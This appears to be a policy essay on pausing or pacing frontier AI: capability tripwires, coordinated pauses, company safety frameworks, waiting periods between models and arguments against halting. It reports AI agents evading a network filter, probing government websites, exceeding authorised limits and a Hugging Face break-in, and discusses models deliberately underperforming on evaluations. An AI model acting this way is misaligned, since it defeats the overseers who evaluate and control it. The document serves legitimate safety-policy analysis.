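For damage, Karnofsky looks for a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both. He also considers how people would respond. If AI made fraud much easier, for instance, early cases might lead banks to improve their defences before losses became very large.

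In principle, he wants the protections to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying AI's benefits. He doesn't put numbers on the two likelihoods. If they are 1% and 10%, both catastrophes have an expected cost of $1 billion, which could justify expensive safeguards but not a long halt to the whole industry. A pause that cost $50 billion and cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than $10 trillion of damage. A much smaller expected benefit would justify a brief delay by one company.

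Karnofsky suggests six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on how to make and release one, and helping a moderately well-funded state program deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern hacking: greatly strengthening a moderately well-funded state's hacking operations, and speeding up the discovery and use of unknown software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. In most of these cases the danger comes from people who misuse the model, so a developer could cross a tripwire even if its model could not escape. The three-condition test is narrower, although Karnofsky's protections include a strong plan for preventing, detecting or countering AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes. He says the science behind such plans is young.

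Karnofsky also proposes a "limit eval" for each tripwire, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can then design simpler tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails one of these would almost certainly fail the limit eval, though passing doesn't show that it could do the whole task. Once a model passes all the simpler tests, developers have to run the limit eval itself. A model that passed it might still do little harm in the real world, but no harder test would be available, so he would treat the capability as a strong possibility and act on it.

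*Responsible scaling policy TLDR* lists the conditions for this kind of scheme to give plenty of warning. Someone must think of every major category of risk and find simple tasks that give very early warning of each. The AI must also make a real effort on the tests. If a model deliberately does badly on a simple test, its failure doesn't show that it lacks the skill, and everything that relies on that test is unreliable.

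One of Aaronson's readers wanted the pause to come before the threshold. Developers would pause until they knew how to build an alarm for dangerous AI, and people could argue about the acceptable level of risk afterwards. Another reader compared AI with the first nuclear explosion, which some experts had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists checked that risk by calculation beforehand, but researchers can't make the equivalent calculation for AI. Aaronson told Filan that mathematical theory explains almost none of the success of deep learning, the method behind current models, so any threshold that developers choose today is partly a guess.

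### Conditional, coordinated and surgical pauses

In the 2023 debate over whether to pause, one contributor proposed that regulators require a halt when a model reached a set level on standard tests, with some margin for error. The developer could resume work only after showing that the danger would not arise. One version would require a pause once a model could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and keep running without help.

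The size of that margin depends on how many times the model can try. Suppose the whole task has ten steps, and a model at the threshold can do only eight of them, each with an 80% chance of success. If it learned to do the other two equally well, it would complete all ten steps on about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). But with 20 independent attempts, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that allows only one attempt could make such a model look much safer than it is.

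The proposal's main attraction is political. People readily agree that nobody should build an AI that would be very dangerous, and a conditional rule doesn't require companies to stop anything they are already doing. Like other pauses that start later, it would also give researchers more capable models to work with. But the rule is harder to explain than a simple ban and easier for companies to game, and it might not trigger a pause in time. The contributor would reduce that last risk by setting the threshold low.

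Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), described how one developer's discovery could lead the others to stop as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
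5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, a company that reports a danger in its own model doesn't lose its lead to its rivals. But the scheme depends on the rivals keeping to the agreement, and they also learn from the report that the dangerous capability is achievable.

*Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a "surgical pause", which developers would start just before AI became dangerous. A leading company or country would then use its limited lead when researchers had the most useful models to study. This requires more precision than the other schemes. If the best models gain 15 points a year on an index and developers misjudge the danger level by five points, they stop four months too early or too late. A developer with a six-month lead would have only two months left to study the most useful models if it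 stopped four months early, and would already have a dangerous model if it stopped four months late.

Stopping on time also requires someone with the power to stop. *Stop AI now* argues that stopping gets harder every day because AI companies are growing richer and society is coming to rely on their products. People who run those companies have said they would slow down if they could. According to the essay, a chief executive who found a dangerous model probably could not stop at the critical moment.

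Karnofsky supports tripwires, though he wrote in an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*, that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He was less sure about a partial pause. If developers found new methods that the pause didn't cover, or people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm, progress might resume much faster than before and with a more intense international race. Badly designed rules could also drive out the more cautious developers and leave the field to the less cautious. A partial pause with many loopholes could therefore be worse than a threshold that triggered a well-enforced halt.

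Others would restrict the use of AI before restricting its development. In a comment on Aaronson's first post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak said that a six-month pause would never happen and that its usefulness was unclear. He thought it made more sense to restrict the deployment of existing models first, because they could already be doing harm, deployment is easier to police, and companies would have much less reason to train models they couldn't deploy. But restricting deployment would not prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A rule to prevent one would have to cover what companies do internally, for example by barring AI systems from carrying out large training runs with little or no supervision.

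### What the companies have promised

By December 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed safety frameworks based on thresholds, and 16 companies had said they would adopt something similar. Karnofsky noted that the companies hadn't explained how they chose their thresholds. The wording was also vague enough that two evaluators could honestly disagree about whether the same model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, and Anthropic to a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe.

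*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company could reach an estimated 52% by adopting the best practices already in use among the 12. Hardly any of the 12 had specified a level of capability at which they would pause development.

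The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards before the release of a model at the High level of danger, and also during the development of one at the Critical level. When its Astra model reached Critical for hacking, OpenAI released it anyway, but limited its full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. It therefore has no commitment to pause in a close race, when it would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't plan on that.

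### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's change of policy supports a common objection to conditional pauses, which is that the people who set a threshold find reasons to move it when it gets close. They would face the last-minute pressure that Dickens describes, and familiarity may make everyone else more willing to accept the change. Two of Aaronson's early alarms had gone off by 2023, and he responded by proposing new ones.

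The Turing test, which dates from 1950, is an older example. A machine passes it by convincing a person that they are talking to another human. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave AI's new ability to fool people in this way as a reason for signing the 2023 letter. He added that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, before progress unexpectedly sped up. Developers carried on, but nobody had ever agreed to stop when a machine passed the test.

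A company can change a threshold in good faith. Karnofsky describes the early ones as educated guesses that companies should refine as they learn. Thorough research before setting any could take years, and by then the dangers might be harder to prevent. A company might discover that a test measures memory instead of skill, or that a new safeguard works better than expected. Such a change is easier to trust if the company makes it before seeing its next model's results and publishes its reasons. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if the company raises a threshold the week after a model crosses it.

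A written threshold is useful even when a company abandons it. People could criticise Anthropic for dropping its pledge because the pledge was public, whereas they might not have noticed if it had dropped a private intention to stop. But criticism doesn't remove the competitive pressure that led to the change. Removing that pressure would require the same threshold to bind Anthropic's rivals, and someone other than the company that had crossed it to decide whether the threshold could be changed.

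## The case for slowing development without halting it

A conditional pause lets developers move as fast as they like until they reach the threshold. Supporters of pacing would limit their speed throughout, so that safety work has more time between models. The term "pacing" spread in July 2026 with the AI employees' petition to Washington. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that the employees avoided the word "pause" and asked only for the means to pace "automated AI development" if that became necessary.

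In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, identify three claims in the petition: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the means to slow it down is a good response. They consider the claims serious but uncertain, and recommend preparations that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. About seven weeks after the petition, the head of one of the companies went further and asked for an actual slowdown.

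### What changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. He compares working on the alignment of that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models are different because researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

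Two things persuaded Amodei that the time had come. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to its growing ability to help build the next generation. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that such a group could exist within six to twelve months. He asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, since Anthropic and others have had similar but less severe ones.

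He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they spent that time on alignment.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this, because some coordination between rivals is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

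None of this is a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

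Only the first reason depends on who else stops. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If so, Amodei's disagreement with people who want a pause is about diplomacy. If not, he needs a much better argument that AI can be made safe at the speed he has in mind, and Mowshowitz can't find one in the essay.

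### Self-improvement as a trigger

Amodei's second essay focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic had warned in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. If systems can build their own successors, people depend much more on their methods for securing, monitoring and shaping those systems.

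It is hard to say when this process has started. As Amodei says, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient, without alarming anyone. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without human involvement or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should try it. A trigger has to fall somewhere between these two cases.

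The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters article, reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR compared Anthropic's recent rate of progress with an earlier one, but that comparison can't by itself separate AI's help from other changes, such as more computing power. OpenAI attributes most of its own recent acceleration in pretraining to long-term research and investment in computing, and only part to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the same is true at Anthropic, a rule that slows automation would remove only part of the acceleration.

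METR's report led many forecasters to expect dangerous AI sooner. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, now treats runaway self-improvement in 2027 as his baseline, and Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. thezvi thinks people revised their views too much, although some were making up for having revised them too little before.

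### The waiting period

Amodei would require a delay between finishing a model and using it to build the next one, rather than try to list which kinds of AI-assisted research are too dangerous. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers must wait 14 days before using it in work meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, they can use older models for that work and the new one for alignment, security and other safety research. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment. He wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

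Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a comparison between a control rod in a nuclear reactor and a wait before one AI model helps to build another. The wait gives people time to study the first model, and it keeps the loop of models helping to build models from accelerating out of control.

A wait of 14 days doesn't set research back by 14 days, because work continues with the older model. Suppose the older model makes a company's research a times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it b times as fast. A waiting period of w days then delays later work by

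w × (1 − a/b)

If the older model doubles the speed of research and the new one multiplies it by 2.5, waiting 14 days to use the new model delays research by 2.8 days, and waiting 75 days delays it by 15. If the new model multiplies the speed by four instead, the same waits delay research by 7 days and about 38. The delay is small when a model improves only slightly on the last and grows with the size of the jump, which is useful in a rule meant to deal with jumps. Nobody has to predict the jump, provided the rule covers the model that brings it.

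Amodei's legal waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it might not cover a model that a company improves in many small steps, none of them significant alone. An agency would have to assess the combined improvement.

The waiting period is the fourth of five principles that Amodei wants in a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the others as risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further. This last principle is a conditional pause. The government could also block an unacceptably dangerous model, even one that a company was only training or using internally.

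An earlier bill that Anthropic had lobbied for was much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An evaluator who saw such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince a federal judge. Because the bill covered only releases, it would not have applied to a model that was dangerous inside the company. The Frontier Act, a separate bill already before Congress, is closer to Amodei's new position. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

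### How much time the rules would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delays with a model of AI progress built at the AI Futures Project. He looks at two milestones: an AI as good at AI research as the best people, which could automate all of that work, and an AI that could do nearly all white-collar jobs.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
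|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer waiting period, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions he considers generous. The delay to the second milestone is longer, presumably because the waits at each generation add up.

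He expects Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining to matter much less. In his model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The company postponed one large training run but not the research that makes such runs more productive.

Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling the same six weeks "very substantial". He is comparing the delay with the gap between competitors. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives, and a delay that sets a company back significantly can still give everyone else almost no extra time.

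Amodei's proposals also seem small compared with his goal of an extra year or two before models reach critical levels. The longer waiting period would provide two to five months by Lifland's estimates, though the agency could extend it and the safety thresholds might add more. But Amodei thinks American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, so a company that slowed by a full year would use up most or all of that lead. thezvi believes the lead is larger, which would leave more room to slow down.

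Lifland thinks even a year or two would be far too short, because he expects that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, even with AI helping in the research. Since the American lead isn't nearly that long, he concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei says little about international coordination in the second essay, and Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough.

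The AI Futures Project would prefer that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China too.

The group has considered several tools for the American part. The US government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. It could limit the capability of the models they use for that research, as a waiting period does temporarily. Or it could allow each new model only after the company had shown that it was safe enough. For now, Lifland prefers the cap to this case-by-case approval. He thinks the science of assessing AI risk is so immature that officials deciding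 whether to block a model would have to make contested judgement calls, though he would still rather they made those decisions than the companies. A cap is easier to check because inspectors can measure computing power. He also supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and he values Anthropic's 14-day version partly as practice.

### A limit that rises with the safeguards

Amodei would limit how fast AI improves. Hours after he published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed also limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want other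 leading developers to make the same commitment.

The limit would rise as safeguards improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says the first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can still follow what a model is doing. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details matter a great deal. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the company as accepting that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

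Under this rule, whether development slows or stops depends on progress in safety research. If safeguards stop improving, the limit stays where it is, and any company that has reached it has to pause. Such a pause may be a real possibility. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but The Free Press Journal reports that he doubts this work will keep up with the fastest progress that AI might make possible in pretraining. He thinks a series of fundamental advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as the milestone for passing the first limit, but nobody has built one yet.

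According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's proposal differs from Amodei's plan mainly in who decides. OpenAI proposes an agreement among companies and gives governments no particular role, whereas Amodei wants a law because he thinks self-regulation isn't enough. OpenAI's founders don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

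### Perplexity as the measure

To set the thresholds, OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations. Developers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token, or piece of text, that actually came next. For N tokens, the score OpenAI tracks is the average

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

This is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower number means better prediction. The Free Press Journal reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning. Powerful skills in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% at GPT-3.5's score to 40% at GPT-4's and 45% at 0.8. Pachocki expects further capabilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68,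 where that probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

He argues that surprising new skills come mainly from better prediction, so people may be able to tell from the score that something is coming before they know what to test for. The measure would also work whether people or machines had done the research. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, speaking personally, prefers it to counting computing power because much of the acceleration seems to come from using the same computing more efficiently.

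But a measure of pretraining can miss much of a model's improvement, as OpenAI's scores show. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining, above all from teaching models to reason at length. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement.

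Comparing companies is also difficult, because they cut text into tokens differently and test on different material. If a second company's method cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the total uncertainty about the text is the same, but the average per token is 11% higher. A model that scores 0.76 by OpenAI's method would then score about 0.84 by the second company's. Only the first score would be past a threshold at 0.8, though both describe equally good predictions of the text. Scoring per character would remove this difference, but not differences in the test material.

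Pachocki acknowledges these problems. In Mint's *Explained*, he adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so equally spaced thresholds would allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date for one. Amodei still welcomed the publication of OpenAI's scores as a step towards a common measure. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, but he still prefers pacing to a pause.

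### What the companies stopped in 2026

Companies tried several forms of slowdown in 2026, and they announced all of them without waiting for a law.

OpenAI described its first pause in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, as it later reported in *Path to Astra*. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of how good Astra was at hacking.

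The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused in response to something its agents had done.

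Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in tests. The decision concerned one product and didn't by itself stop anyone from developing the next model.

Anthropic's delay in November is the only one of the four that didn't follow an incident or a bad test result.

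| Case | What stopped | What set it off | Length | What allowed, or would allow, work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release; the largest planned training run | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; until 28 August for the large run | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Agents acting outside their limits | Open-ended when announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
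| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | Shelved | OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next flagship model | No incident; a precaution | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security |

In each case the company decided when it had done enough, but a company can finish the work it set itself and still not know whether its model is safe. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. The August pause had improved the security around the model, which doesn't show that the model itself is safe.

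The pauses produced some safety work. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used its delay to put more people on security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but the company seems to have had plenty to do during the delay.

They also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, which the company gives as a reason for common standards. It says it paused in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable rules. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety framework already lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company with such a rule may become less cautious when its rivals do.

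### Outside checks and the advantage to incumbents

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the day it begins. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share sale documents, filed on 26 October. The writer takes this as evidence that the schedule did change, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties. But he considers Anthropic's presentation of the delay a month later a sales pitch. The company's products kept appearing on time, including two new models ten days before the shares began trading.

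His criticism of the 14-day rule is more damaging. The rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could qualify and still make later models more capable. Evaluators inside the company could question such decisions, which is one reason Amodei put them first in his plan. thezvi reports that the companies haven't fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits and risk reports will restrain a company that wants to game them.

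Other critics suspect that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports his view that regulation designed for companies that can afford many lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and keep everyone else out. In September, President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax".

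Le Pogam's objection is stronger against some of the five principles than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which would burden a new company more than Anthropic. The waiting period would instead favor companies behind the leader if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because the leader would have to wait while they caught up. Two of Amodei's other positions are also odd choices for someone trying to protect an incumbent. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with the federal rules.

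## The case against pausing now

Some opponents of a pause agree that AI could cause a catastrophe but think that stopping now would make one more likely, or that the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Others might accept a pause in principle but don't see how a company or country could risk pausing while its rivals continued.

### Overhang and a sudden restart

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, makes the broadest case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argues that governments probably couldn't agree on a worldwide pause, because each would gain so much by staying out or cheating. Even if they did agree, she argues, they would need a global authority to enforce the pause, which would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

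Most of Belrose's essay is about the pause she considers realistic, in which some Western countries stop training larger models while chips keep improving. She expects safety research to stall without new models to test, and she also worries about what happens when training resumes. When AI improves gradually, people can use well-tested models to help align a successor that is only modestly more capable, and they have time to correct mistakes. After a large jump, they may not get a second try. Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps and that the overhang from a pause could produce one. Someone who fears capability jumps could oppose a pause for that reason alone.

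The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts and on what accumulates meanwhile. Belrose uses the computing power that a given sum buys, which doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. After T years, the same money would buy

2^(T/2.5)

times as much. That is 16 times as much after ten years, but only 15% more after six months. The total computing power that companies own can grow much faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, assumes that it doubles every six months, even while training has stopped. A two-year pause would then leave companies with 16 times the computing power they started with. They would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, though they would still need some to serve customers.

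Even a large overhang might only return AI to roughly the level it would have reached without the pause. People would have gained some time but lost the chance to learn from the models in between. Lifting the pause in stages would restore some of that chance. Belrose doubts that governments would follow a careful schedule, and notes that the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

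Her argument also assumes that progress would be gradual without a pause. In 2023 she could support this by citing the diminishing returns from larger training runs. The assumption is weaker now that METR has found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, because AI-assisted research might bring sudden gains even without a pause. Such research might also make progress more abrupt when a pause ends.

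Belrose is more hopeful about alignment than most supporters of a pause. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. She argues that training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, since the plan wouldn't help the model score well. But a hidden habit that did help it score well could survive, and developers may not understand the numbers they can read.

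She expects a partial pause to push work towards less careful people. Illegal laboratories could rent computing power abroad, and the researchers least worried about safety could work remotely for companies in countries that hadn't paused. Governments in those countries might also spend more on AI to get ahead during the pause.

### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, is unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He objects to a long pause, and thinks that people who ask for a brief one may get a long one. He estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose restrictions on advanced AI that delay its spread by more than ten years and have no predictable end.

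His precedents include both temporary and lasting restrictions. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But the three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that Germany announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. In the United States, building nuclear plants is still legal, but nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening the rules.

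Barnett sees two reasons why an AI pause might become indefinite, as Germany's did. First, if developers have to prove that a model is safe before they resume, they may never manage it, because the main worry is a model that hides its intentions even under close examination. Second, the overhang would grow with every month of the pause, so officials who refused to restart in June because they feared a sudden jump in capability would have more reason to refuse in December.

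This second reason would be weaker if the pause also stopped the growth in computing power, or if governments raised the permitted size of training runs in small steps. Barnett considers a very slow restart plausible but thinks it would have a similar effect to an indefinite ban. The effects would differ more if governments published the schedule in advance and kept to it.

A decades-long pause would need increasingly intrusive enforcement because training keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, 10²⁴ FLOP might eventually be enough to train human-level AI, and that much computing cost only about $1 million in 2023. Barnett thinks stopping everyone who could afford it might take a global police state. He would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the arguments for such a catastrophe abstract and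 unsupported by the behaviour of real systems. Someone who finds the incidents of 2026 more convincing could share his reasoning and still support a long pause.

Critics warn that developers could easily escape a pause by moving abroad, or that a pause could hold back advanced AI for decades. Both dangers count against starting one because governments don't know beforehand which they will face, even though the same pause wouldn't have both problems.

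### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds that superintelligence might save some of the people who would die during a pause. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out many of the dangers. He now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

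He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it immediately then gives them a longer life on average than never building it when

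(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%.

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas most people who want a pause want to build it later, if at all.

Bostrom's timing model deals with that choice. It has four quantities: the chance p₀ that an immediate launch would kill everyone, the rate r at which safety work reduces that chance, the yearly death rate m₀ before a launch (1/40) and the yearly death rate m₁ after a successful one (1/1400). The best time to wait is

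t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. Some values from the formula show how the answer changes:

| Risk of launching today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none |
| 20% | 10% | about 8 months |
| 20% | 50% | about 2.6 years |
| 20% | 90% | about 1.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | about 9.4 years |
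| 50% | 50% | about 3.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If it hardly reduces the risk, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough.

None of this rules out a short pause. With a risk of 20%, a six-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to about 19%. Bostrom's case for pausing late also assumes that safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study a system capable of general, human-level work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, followed by perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress. He therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

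In his model, the danger comes at launch, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. A pause that began only when a more capable system was ready might therefore come too late. Dickens's argument that stopping gets harder as profits grow would also apply to it.

The moral standpoint matters at least as much as the numbers. Matthew Barnett cites a 2003 paper in which Bostrom took future generations into account and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it reduced the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. Someone who gives future people even a little weight will usually accept a longer wait than the 2026 model supports.

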